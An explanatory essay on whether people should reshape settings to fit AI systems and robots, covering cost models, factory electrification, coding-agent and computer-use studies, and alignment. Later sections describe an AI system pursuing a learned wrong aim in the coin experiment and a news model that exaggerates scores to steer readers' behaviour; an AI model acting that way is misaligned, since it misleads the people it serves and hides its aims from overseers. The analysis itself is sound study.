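Sipper (2001), in *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, gave a simulated robot a fixed program that did little more than steer towards light. To get the robot across a room full of obstacles, he had software redesign the room. The software tried thousands of layouts, kept the better ones and combined them. A layout scored better if the robot took less time, came closer to two marked points and had fewer lamps guiding it.

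When the software could only place lamps, its best layouts had an average score of 806, where lower is better. When it could also move the room's five inner walls, the average fell to 351, and a single lamp was enough. However, each lamp added 100 to the score, while moving a wall added nothing. In a real building, somebody would have to pay for moving the walls, and the people who used the old rooms would lose them.

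### How a change of setting makes a task easier

*Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (1996), by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, explains how changing the setting works. It is about animals and people, who often alter their surroundings, for example by damming a stream or tidying a kitchen, instead of becoming more skilful.

Kirsh describes a task as a graph of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state, a situation in which the creature or machine has to choose what to do. Each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another, and an action can take time, use energy or risk failure. Doing the task means finding a path from a starting state to the goal.

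Suppose a company runs a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. Its state is its position in the building and whatever is around it, such as a closed door. Its actions are moving, turning and waiting, and the aim is to take as few minutes as possible.

The hospital could make this task easier in several ways. If porters keep spare beds out of the corridor, the robot never sets out facing a blocked route, so some of its starting states disappear. If an electrician fits the doors with radio-controlled openers, the robot gains a new action, opening a door. If a builder replaces a raised door sill with a ramp, the same action, driving forward, takes the robot through the doorway instead of leaving it stuck. A bay halfway along a narrow corridor would add a choice point where the robot could pull in to let a trolley pass.

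Numbered signs at the junctions would not change the graph. The robot could still make the same moves between the same places, but it would need less computation to work out where it was. Kirsh calls this improving a task's "cognitive congeniality", and illustrates it with a card game. Two players take turns to pick from cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to hold three cards that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. The possible moves are the same, but the players can look for a line instead of doing sums.

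Kirsh also counts refusing hard cases as a way of removing starting states. A beaver that skips difficult streams is left with easier ones to dam, although it has changed none of them. A deployer does the same by limiting the conditions in which a system operates.

He also treats scouting ahead as a change in what actions lead to. In his example, a lion that attacks a herd without looking can expect a return of 4.5. If it first climbs a hill to see where the animals are, it can expect 5, so the climb is worth making if the effort takes less than 0.5 off that return. Strictly, the climb changes only what the lion knows, but a deployer could use the same calculation to decide whether to survey a building before sending in a robot.

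### When one task's gain is another's loss

A change that helps with one task can harm another. Chimpanzees that leave a good nut-cracking stone in a handy place don't have to search for one later, but Kirsh notes that the stone may also attract predators. He distinguishes changes that make one task easier and no other task harder, which economists call Pareto improvements, from changes that make some tasks harder but bring gains that outweigh the loss.

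Kirsh mostly adds up the gains and losses of a single creature, which gets the nuts and also faces the predators. In the hospital, the gains and losses fall on different people. The company gets a faster robot, while porters have to wheel spare beds to a storeroom, and a confused patient might follow the robot through a door that used to stay shut. Even if the gain outweighs the loss, the porters are worse off unless somebody compensates them.

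### A break-even sum

Suppose the company wants its robots to work in *n* hospitals. It can improve the robot once, at a cost of *F*, until it copes with hospitals as they are. Or it can have each hospital changed, which costs the company *c* and costs other people *e*, mostly in time and inconvenience. If both routes work equally well, the company prefers to change the hospitals whenever

*nc* < *F*

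But changing the hospitals is cheaper for everyone taken together only when

*n*(*c* + *e*) < *F*

With invented numbers, let *F* be $6 million, *c* $40,000 and *e* $80,000.

| Hospitals | Cost to the company of changing them | Cost to everyone of changing them | Company prefers to | Cheaper overall to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | $1.2 million | $3.6 million | change the hospitals | change the hospitals |
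| **100** | $4 million | $12 million | change the hospitals | improve the robot |
| **200** | $8 million | $24 million | improve the robot | improve the robot |

Between 50 and 150 hospitals, the company's choice is the wrong one for the company, staff and patients combined. At 100 hospitals, leaving the robot as it is saves the company $2 million but costs staff and patients $8 million. If the company had to compensate them, it would improve the robot.

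The company can also change too few places. Ramps help people with trolleys and wheelchairs, so a hospital that needs only ramps might gain from the work. If that benefit is worth $10,000, *e* is minus $10,000, and changing hospitals is cheaper overall for up to 200 of them. The company gets none of the benefit, so for the company, changing hospitals is still cheaper only for up to 150.

Sometimes a public body also pays the deployer's share, as one did in Japan for the equipment beside the priority lane for trucks. The deployer's own *c* is then close to zero, so it will prefer to change the setting no matter how many places there are.

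Timing matters too, because *F* falls as technology improves. Suppose there are 30 hospitals and *F* halves every year. Improving the robot would become the cheaper choice overall after about nine months, but the company would prefer to change hospitals until about two years and four months had passed. If *F* fell by only 10 per cent a year, improving the robot would become cheaper overall after nearly five years, and the company would prefer it after just over fifteen.

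Waiting also leaves the hospitals without a robot in the meantime. If *F* halves in a year, waiting that long and then improving the robot would save $600,000 compared with changing 30 hospitals now, or $20,000 per hospital. Waiting therefore makes sense only if a year of the robot's work is worth less than $20,000 per hospital.

*F* is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A builder can quote a price for a ramp, but engineers trying to make a robot handle any corridor may spend the $6 million and fail. That risk is a good reason to choose the ramp when the two totals are close. The company can also combine the two approaches by changing the few most awkward hospitals and improving the robot enough for the rest.

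### When each side waits for the other

Some changes are useful only if somebody else makes a matching one. A shop gets nothing from adding WebMCP tools to its pages if no AI agent uses them, and an agent's maker gets nothing from supporting WebMCP if no shop offers those tools.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side has to spend 2 on its part of the work and gains 5 if both do their parts. Each cell lists the shop's result first and the agent maker's second.

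| | Agent maker supports the tools | Agent maker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop adds tools** | 3, 3 | −2, 0 |
| **Shop doesn't** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Economists call this a coordination game. Once both sides have acted, neither has a reason to back out. But the first to act would lose 2 unless the other followed, so both may wait indefinitely for something they both want.

If the shop thinks the agent maker will act with probability *p*, adding tools brings the shop an average of 5*p* − 2, which is worthwhile only when *p* is above 0.4. A promise from a large agent maker could therefore be enough to get shops started. A company that runs many shops' websites, as Shopify does, can also make the choice for those shops by adding the tools to all of their sites. The Federal Reserve forced the use of magnetic numbers on cheques when it stopped accepting cheques without them.

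A shared standard also reduces the number of changes needed. If 1,000 shops and 10 agent makers used private formats, they would have to build a separate connection for every pair, or 10,000 in total. With one shared format, each shop and each agent maker builds its own side once, for a total of 1,010 changes.

The table covers only shops and agent makers. Both could be happy with a standard even if shops then neglected the pages that customers without agents still use.

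### Rearranging the factory

The strongest case that accommodation is a normal part of technical progress comes from economic history. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), Paul David argued that American factories gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged them. At the time, computers were spreading fast while measured productivity grew slowly, which puzzled economists. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, David presented electrification as an earlier case of the same delay.

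In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

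At first, many owners replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single electric motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Such changes could save fuel, but energy usually made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even cutting energy costs by a quarter would have lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

Some owners then gave each machine its own motor. This let them place machines in the order of the work, and the US Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building. In 1901, the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who often got 20 to 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so he had a reason to choose encouraging examples.

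The gains took decades to appear in national figures. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Over that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80 per cent.

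Owners had delayed largely because their old factories still worked and replacing them didn't pay. Electricity from power companies also didn't become much cheaper until the 1910s. But David and Wright don't credit electricity with the whole surge. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and wages had risen sharply, so employers became choosier about hiring and kept workers longer. David's 1990 article and a study by Bakker and colleagues (2019) attributed between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

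In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) tested the story on individual factories, using records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10 per cent and total factor productivity by 9 per cent relative to mills that did not. Extra machines explained little of these gains, and the electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts or make more valuable cloth.

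Rearrangement is the most likely remaining explanation, but Damron had no floor plans and could not observe it directly. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also more productive than those that combined it with steam or water, as David's argument predicts. That comparison is weaker because it is between different mills, and better-run mills may have electrified completely sooner.

As the deployer, a mill owner paid for the new equipment and stood to gain from it, and so took most of the costs into account when deciding. Electrification raised wages by about 4.5 per cent for the best-paid men and about 3.5 per cent for the best-paid women, but the lowest-paid workers got no increase.

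Factory electrification is an imperfect example of accommodating a machine, because electric motors could turn the old shafts and did not need a new layout. Steam power had forced owners to line up their machines under a shaft, and electric motors let them arrange the machines to suit the work. A hospital that clears its corridors for a robot is doing something closer to what factory owners did for steam. Electrification is good evidence that a new technology brings greater benefits when people reorganise around it, but it doesn't show that people should accept whatever layout a machine requires.

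### Firms that reorganise around AI

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, expected computers to follow a similar course. They would need new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits, which would take decades to put in place. He warned that no market mechanism guaranteed a good result.

The best recent test of this idea is a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, reported in *Mapping AI into Production*. All the firms got access to leading AI models, credits to use them, and technical training, according to a summary by Harvard D^3, a research institute. A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI.

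The firms that saw the case studies found 44 per cent more uses for AI and were 18 per cent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other firms, and they sought 39.5 per cent less outside investment. Since both groups had the same models, better technology can't explain the difference. But the revenue gains were largest in the top tenth of firms, so a typical firm may have gained much less. Like somebody building a new mill, start-ups also have few old routines to dismantle.

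Established manufacturers have had a harder time. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used US Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before chatbots became widespread. Greater use of AI was associated with slightly lower productivity at first. A second method, which focuses on plants that would adopt AI only if they had the right skills, put the productivity loss at about 44 per cent. McElheran and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't apply to firms that were already well prepared for AI.

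Older plants suffered most of the damage. About half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had made them more productive, so reorganising can do harm if it removes something that worked. Early adopters that survived later grew faster than other firms. This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out businesses that failed during the change.

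Large companies show a similar dip and recovery in profits. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how thoroughly America's largest listed companies used AI, based on their annual reports. In 2025, only 11 per cent had built it deeply into their business. Profit margins were lower among firms in the early stages of adoption and higher among those that had gone furthest, but revenue per employee showed no clear difference. Yu and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the higher margins, and profitable firms can better afford to reorganise.

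Some necessary changes are outside a firm's control. North Carolina factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify, and a firm adopting AI may similarly depend on data and expertise that its industry has yet to develop. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) measures this kind of readiness in a technical field by how often AI patents also belong to that field. Patents are a rough guide because they record inventions, not whether ordinary workplaces can use them.

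New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms* compares start-ups that did this with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native start-ups had 25 per cent fewer staff, and their shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15 per cent lower. Investors valued them about as highly as the larger firms, which suggests that investors expect each employee to produce more, though a valuation is only a forecast. If such firms replace ones that would have trained more beginners, some young people will find it harder to get a first job, and the firms' accounts won't show this harm.

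## Do better AI systems need less accommodation?

A firm that reorganises around today's AI may find in a few years that the technology no longer needs the new arrangement. Perhaps accommodation is a temporary aid that people can drop once the systems improve. Waymo's cars, for example, have a good record around pedestrians who were never trained to behave differently near them. But an accommodation can also remain after the systems improve. Americans still write ZIP codes on their letters, although postal machines can now read nearly all handwriting.

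An AI system may need an accommodation to do a job at all, or only to do it more cheaply. Better systems should be able to do more jobs in ordinary settings, but they may still work faster or make fewer mistakes in settings arranged for them.

A good test would give the same tasks to weaker and stronger systems, with and without the accommodation. If stronger systems need it less, it should raise their success rate less. This test is hard to do on a street, but a researcher can copy a computer program, change one thing about it and test an AI agent on both copies.

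### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers keep a project's code in a folder called a repository. Many now add a text file for AI agents, often named AGENTS.md, which explains how the code is organised, how to test it and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They took 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had added such a file, and 300 from popular repositories that had none. Four agents attempted the tasks without a file and with an AI-written one. On the 138 tasks, the agents also tried the developers' own files.

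The AI-written files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point on the popular repositories and two points on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. All three changes could easily be due to chance. The effect on cost was clearer. AI-written files made the agents 20 to 23 per cent more expensive to run, and developers' files made them about 19 per cent more expensive.

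The agents had acted on the files. When a file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it when the file didn't mention it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. But descriptions of how the repository was organised didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner.

All the tasks were in Python, which the models handle well, and each agent tried each task only once. Success meant only that the finished code passed its tests. Agents got no credit for following instructions in the file about a project's house style, so some of the extra money may have bought something the experiment didn't measure.

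Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller study in July with newer models, using 17 tasks from three Python repositories and repeating each three times. Anthropic's Claude Code passed 53 per cent of its runs without a context file and 56 per cent with one. OpenAI's Codex passed 59 per cent without one and 57 per cent with one. The study had so few tasks that it would have missed a 30-point improvement more than 40 per cent of the time. Khatri estimates that the effect in these runs was below 10 to 15 points, which doesn't rule out a larger effect elsewhere.

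The failures help explain the result. In one task, the agent had to write code that renewed a login token before it expired, but the code waited for a failure and then tried again. A general guide to the repository was unlikely to correct this design mistake.

One file did seem to save time by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt was about ten minutes shorter. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, but it makes sense that knowing which tests are slow would save an agent time. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found that agents finished sooner and wrote less with a file than without one, which conflicts with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues measured. The two findings can both be right if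 some files save work and others create it.

Even the smaller models in these studies had no clear need for instruction files, so the studies don't show that better models need them less. A developer should probably keep the file short and include only what an agent can't easily discover, such as which tests are slow.

### Tidy code

Programmers have long tried to write code that other people can follow. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked whether such code helps AI too. They used CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 for how easily people can understand code. They collected 5,000 short Python programs from programming competitions, half scoring 9 or more ("tidy" in the table below) and half scoring less.

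Five medium-sized models had to reorganise every program without changing what it did. Anthropic's larger Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running on the same model, each had to do this for 1,000 of the programs. If a program then failed its tests, the AI had broken it.

| | Untidy programs broken | Tidy programs broken | Reduction in breakages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granite** | 62.8% | 53.5% | 15% |
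| **Gemma** | 59.4% | 44.3% | 25% |
| **GLM** | 50.0% | 39.9% | 20% |
| **GPT (gpt-oss-20b)** | 47.0% | 35.9% | 24% |
| **Qwen** | 27.8% | 19.3% | 31% |
| **Sonnet 4.5** | 16.0% | 13.2% | 17% |
| **Claude Code** | 5.2% | 3.8% | 27% |

At first sight, these results support the hypothesis that better AI systems need less accommodation. The medium-sized models broke tidy programs 8.6 to 15.1 percentage points less often than untidy ones. For Sonnet and Claude Code, the differences were under three points and could be due to chance. These two were tested on a smaller sample, but it was large enough to make a true difference of 8.6 points unlikely.

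But the figures in the last column don't shrink as the systems improve. Claude Code broke 26 untidy programs and 19 tidy ones, a proportional reduction similar to that of much weaker models. This reduction is very uncertain because there were so few breakages. Still, tidy code might keep preventing about a quarter of an AI's mistakes even as the AI makes fewer of them.

Claude Code also broke less code partly because it attempted smaller changes. It often just renamed variables or tidied the spacing, and most programs' CodeHealth scores didn't change. Competition code doesn't represent a company's software well, since people write it in a hurry and then abandon it. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth score.

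Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, used larger programs that people maintain. They had AI agents make a messier or cleaner version of each of six repositories without changing how it behaved. Claude Code, now running on Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, or 660 runs in total.

The AI system passed 91.3 per cent of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1 per cent on the messier code. But on the cleaner code it used 7 to 8 per cent fewer tokens and returned 34 per cent less often to files it had already edited. This is the best evidence in software that an accommodation can help a strong system work more efficiently even when the system doesn't need it.

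The saving isn't dependable. The agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner code in 16 tasks and more in 11, not counting six simple tasks included as a check. Cleaning helped most when a task involved several parts of a program. When cleaning only split one long procedure into many small ones, the agent had more places to look. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the software they used to measure cleanliness.

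If a company spends $100,000 a year on coding agents, cleaner code might save it about $7,000 of that, which wouldn't pay a programmer for long. The company would need another reason to clean up its code, such as making it easier for its own staff to work on.

A single task may also be too short to show the damage from messy code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) looked at pairs of tasks in which the second built on the code from the first. The second task went worse when an agent, rather than a person, had written the earlier code. If agents write most of a program, messy code could build up until it affects whether they succeed.

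### Using the screens that people use

Agents have improved fastest at using ordinary computer screens. OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a computer running Linux. When researchers introduced it in 2024, the best model completed 12 per cent of the tasks and people completed 72 per cent (*Desktop-Delta Bench*, 2026). By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 was completing 86 per cent of a revised version (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). It did so without the accessibility tree that screen readers use.

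Longer tasks are harder for AI systems. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 tasks that typically take a person more than an hour and a half. At first, the best system fully completed about a fifth of them. Steel.dev, a company that tracks such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1's scores as 77.9 per cent with partial credit for unfinished tasks and 41.7 per cent when only completed tasks count. Anthropic had changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier result.

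The broadest recent test, published in November, is *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026). It gave nine models 300 tasks on six kinds of system, with only screenshots as input. The human comparison group had basic computer skills and hadn't seen the tasks before.

| Tasks completed | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linux** | 74.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 95.8% |
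| **Web** | 76.9% | 70.8% | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| **Android** | 72.6% | 81.3% | 77.1% | 66.7% |
| **Windows** | 78.4% | 62.5% | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| **macOS** | 79.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 39.6% |
| **iPhone (iOS)** | 75.2% | 41.7% | 33.3% | 18.8% |

The best agents now do better than these people on Linux and the web, using screens designed for people. On an iPhone, though, the best agent completes little more than half as many tasks as they do. Training may explain some of the difference, since OSWorld runs on Linux and its popularity gave developers a reason to train agents for it. If so, the gap on phones could close quickly too.

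Many of the tasks used imitation shops, banks and social networks that the researchers had built. Real websites also have advertisements, CAPTCHAs and owners who don't want agents there.

These results weaken the case that websites must change before agents can use them, but they don't show whether a separate interface is still cheaper. It was much cheaper in the Mannheim experiment with simulated shops, but that experiment used models from 2025. Repeating it with current models would show whether the gaps in accuracy and cost have both closed.

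### Robots in rooms made for people

Since about 2019, Japan's economy ministry has promoted "robot-friendly environments", which are offices, shops and food factories arranged so that fairly simple robots can work there. With the ministry's support, building owners, lift manufacturers and robot companies have drawn up common rules for how a robot calls a lift. A wheeled delivery robot then doesn't need an arm to press the button or a camera to find it.

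Makers of humanoid robots prefer not to change buildings. Stairs, shelves and door handles already suit the human body, so a robot with roughly the same shape and skills could use them. The robot's maker pays a large cost once, while Japan's approach requires a smaller change in every building.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots, which Parada (2026) presented in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as its most capable yet. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

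That is impressive for a job that requires finding and gripping loose parts. But Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If each attempt was one bracket, a robot moving 500 in a shift would get 20 wrong, and somebody would have to notice the mistakes. A car factory is also an easier place for a robot than a home because the parts are known and the floors are level.

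Results for the previous model, from July, depended heavily on the setting. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid successfully picked things up 76 per cent of the time from a shelf, 68 per cent from a table and 46 per cent from the floor. That robot would have been more useful in a household that kept things off the floor. The newer model may have narrowed these differences.

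Robots have also surprised experts. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household tests for humanoids said he had "wildly underestimated" what simple grippers and cameras could do. He had expected that putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but developers got robots to do both by giving them more demonstrations. However, a person may have to guide a robot through a task hundreds of times, so teaching it each new task in an unchanged home can take a lot of work.

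General-purpose language models can now control some robots too, but their success depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they have to move each joint themselves, but can complete real tasks when they send commands to a controller already trained to move the robot. Newer models are much better at this, but even they can't control a humanoid without such a controller.

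Such a controller helps the model by making each step easier, much as a ramp helps a robot on wheels. But the controller is part of the machine, so the robot's maker pays for it and nobody else has to move a bed or clear a floor.

### Why keep an accommodation that isn't necessary?

An accommodation can outlast the need for it simply because it saves money. Let *s* be the saving in running costs per task, *d* the drop in the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss from a mistake, *n* the number of tasks a year and *u* the yearly cost of keeping the accommodation. It is worth keeping when

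*n*(*s* + *dL*) > *u*

In the Mannheim experiment, using NLWeb instead of ordinary pages saved 42 cents per task, which gives a value for *s*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop gets 1,000 orders a year through agents and its agent interface costs $2,000 a year to maintain. The $420 saved each year doesn't cover the maintenance. If the interface also prevents a mistake in one order out of 50, and each mistake costs $100, the annual benefit rises to $2,420 and the interface is worth keeping.

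As models become cheaper, *s* will shrink, and the case for accommodation will depend more on preventing mistakes. Burdens on other people also become harder to justify. A driverless-car company that can't run its service unless pedestrians wait longer can at least offer them a new service in return. But if its cars already run well, it is asking pedestrians to wait so that it can save money.

Speed is becoming a weaker reason to adapt computers for AI agents. *cua-speedrun* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents took longer than people on the same tasks. OpenAI now estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 75 for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is less than half what a person typically takes, though it often leaves part of the work undone. Robots have less time to respond. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language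 models pause for a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. If a robot can call a lift by radio, it doesn't have to work out which button to press while people wait behind it.

Reliability matters more as people give agents more important work. In the test by Shen and colleagues, one agent sent the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left one out. A bank could give each transfer a unique number and refuse to process any number twice. This would protect customers from a very capable agent that makes this mistake once in 10,000 transfers, and also when they click twice themselves because a page is slow.

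A better system may need more accommodation to be safe. Once an agent can find and use a bank's payment page, it can send money to the wrong person or empty the account. The bank then has more reason to give it an interface that allows only small transfers and requires the customer's approval for anything larger.

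## Is an AI system aligned if people changed to fit it?

A bank can limit its customers' losses by letting an AI agent make only small transfers. The limit works whether the agent misreads an account number, which is a failure of ability, or pursues something the customer never asked for, which is a failure of alignment. Small losses therefore don't show that the agent has good aims.

### Ability and aims

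Most accommodations make up for a system's limited ability. Cheque-reading machines couldn't read ordinary ink under a rubber stamp, so banks changed the ink. A car that fails to recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk has a perception problem, which better aims wouldn't fix.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates the difference between a mistake and misalignment with an AI system whose designer wants it to make money on the stock market. If the system loses money because it was wrong about a share price, the designer didn't intend the loss, but the system was still trying to do what the designer wanted. It resembles an employee who gives a bad presentation, while a misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company.

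A capable system can also have the wrong aim. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. At first the coin appeared in one place, and the system learned to go there. When the coin appeared somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot.

If the researchers had responded by always putting the coin back in its old place, the system would have collected it every time, and anyone who saw only the scores would have assumed that it was aiming for the coin. An accommodation can therefore hide a bad aim as well as a lack of ability, and somebody has to remove the accommodation to find out which. With the coin in a new place, a system that merely lacked skill would head for it and miss.

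Repeating the same task is a less conclusive test for misalignment. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) links failures that follow a consistent pattern to misalignment, and failures that vary between attempts to something like industrial accidents. But a car that can't detect cyclists at night will fail in the same way every night without having a wrong aim.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. If an agent running a power grid burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance, they class that as a mistake. They use "structural risks" for harms that arise between many people, companies and systems, and that nobody could prevent by fixing just one of them. By these definitions, if a fleet of driverless cars did exactly what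 its developer wanted while cities gradually took road space away from pedestrians, the pedestrians' loss wouldn't count as misalignment.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a looser use of "alignment", to mean that a system reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. In that sense, closing a road to pedestrians would make a driverless car better aligned because it would complete more trips, which is a good reason to distinguish alignment from ability.

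Accommodations matter for alignment when they hide a system's wrong aim, as the fixed coin would, or change what people want from the system. A change in what people want is harder to notice because nobody complains afterwards.

### The shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list includes butter but he has put margarine in his basket, the mistake is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, the shopper corrects a mismatch by changing the basket and the detective by changing his list. Philosophers now call this a difference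 in "direction of fit".

What people want from an AI system is like a shopper's list, and what the system does is like the basket. If the two differ, the system's makers should change the system. A forecast of what people will do is like a detective's list of what the shopper buys, so if people do something else, the forecaster should change the forecast.

The common definition of alignment requires only that an AI system match what people want, so it doesn't distinguish between changing the system and changing the people. In the same way, a shopper can make a list match a basket by crossing off the butter that isn't there. If a school stops caring about essays because its scoring machine can't read them, the machine can count as aligned under this definition even though only the school changed.

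Shoppers sometimes have good reasons to change their lists. A man who learns that his guest is allergic to milk now wants margarine instead of butter. Another shopper may settle for margarine because the shop has run out of butter, while still preferring butter. It would be more worrying if the shop made a bigger profit on margarine and had quietly rewritten the shopper's list.

The answer depends on what the system is supposed to be aligned with. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that "value" can stand for many things, including instructions, intentions and preferences. If alignment means satisfying whatever preferences people's behaviour reveals, a company can achieve it by changing their behaviour. If it means serving people's interests, changing their behaviour isn't enough, but somebody then has to decide what their interests are.

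Some people affected by an AI system never get to tell it what they want. A driverless car's passengers tell it where to go, and its maker decides how it should drive, but someone waiting at the kerb has never had the chance to give it their wishes.

### Predictions that change people

A bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate. The higher payments then make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that affect what they predict. The bank's prediction is like the list kept by Anscombe's detective, which is meant to record what a shopper buys, except that here the list also changes what the shopper buys.

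Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model in use. Write D(*m*) for the data that people produce while model *m* is in use, and R(*m*, *k*) for the average error of model *k* on those data. A model *s* is "performatively stable" if

R(*s*, *s*) ≤ R(*s*, *k*) for every model *k*

No other model would do better on the data that people produce while *s* is in use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model *b* is "performatively optimal" if

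R(*b*, *b*) ≤ R(*m*, *m*) for every model *m*

Here each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. The two conditions can be met by different models, because retraining fits a model to people's current behaviour, while finding the optimal model also requires accounting for how each model would change that behaviour.

Companies often retrain their models as new data come in. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in people, and if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together.

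They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a news app. Suppose that half of the app's readers are football fans, and that without the app's influence, 70 per cent of fans and 30 per cent of other readers would open a certain football story. The app estimates each reader's chance of opening the story, giving fans a score of 0.5 + *t* and everyone else a score of 0.5 − *t*. It displays the story more prominently to people with higher scores, which raises a fan's chance of opening it to 0.7 + 0.2*t* and lowers another reader's to 0.3 − 0.2*t*.

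The first model learns from readers whom the app hasn't yet influenced, so it gives fans a score of 70 per cent. Once it is in use, 74 per cent of fans open the story. The company retrains the model, which now gives fans a score of 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent of them open the story. Retraining continues to raise the score until it matches the share of fans who open the story. This happens when 0.5 + *t* = 0.7 + 0.2*t*, so *t* = 0.25 and the stable score is 75 per cent.

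The average squared error on the app's own readers is 0.25 − 0.4*t* + 0.6*t*², which is lowest when *t* is one third.

| | Score for fans | Fans who open the story | Error on the app's readers | Error on uninfluenced readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First model** | 70% | 74% | 0.194 | 0.210 |
| **Stable model** | 75% | 75% | 0.188 | 0.213 |
| **Optimal model** | 83% | 77% | 0.183 | 0.228 |

The guess that fans will open the story and others won't was right 70 per cent of the time before the company launched the app, and is right 75 per cent of the time with the stable model. The company might credit its software for the improvement, but the software is no better at predicting who will open the story when it appears in a neutral position, where the same guess is still right only 70 per cent of the time.

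The optimal model gives fans a score of 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent of them open the story. The exaggeration lowers the overall error because it makes readers behave more predictably, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. The model is optimal only in the sense that it minimises the company's measured error, and it does worst of the three on readers who haven't been influenced.

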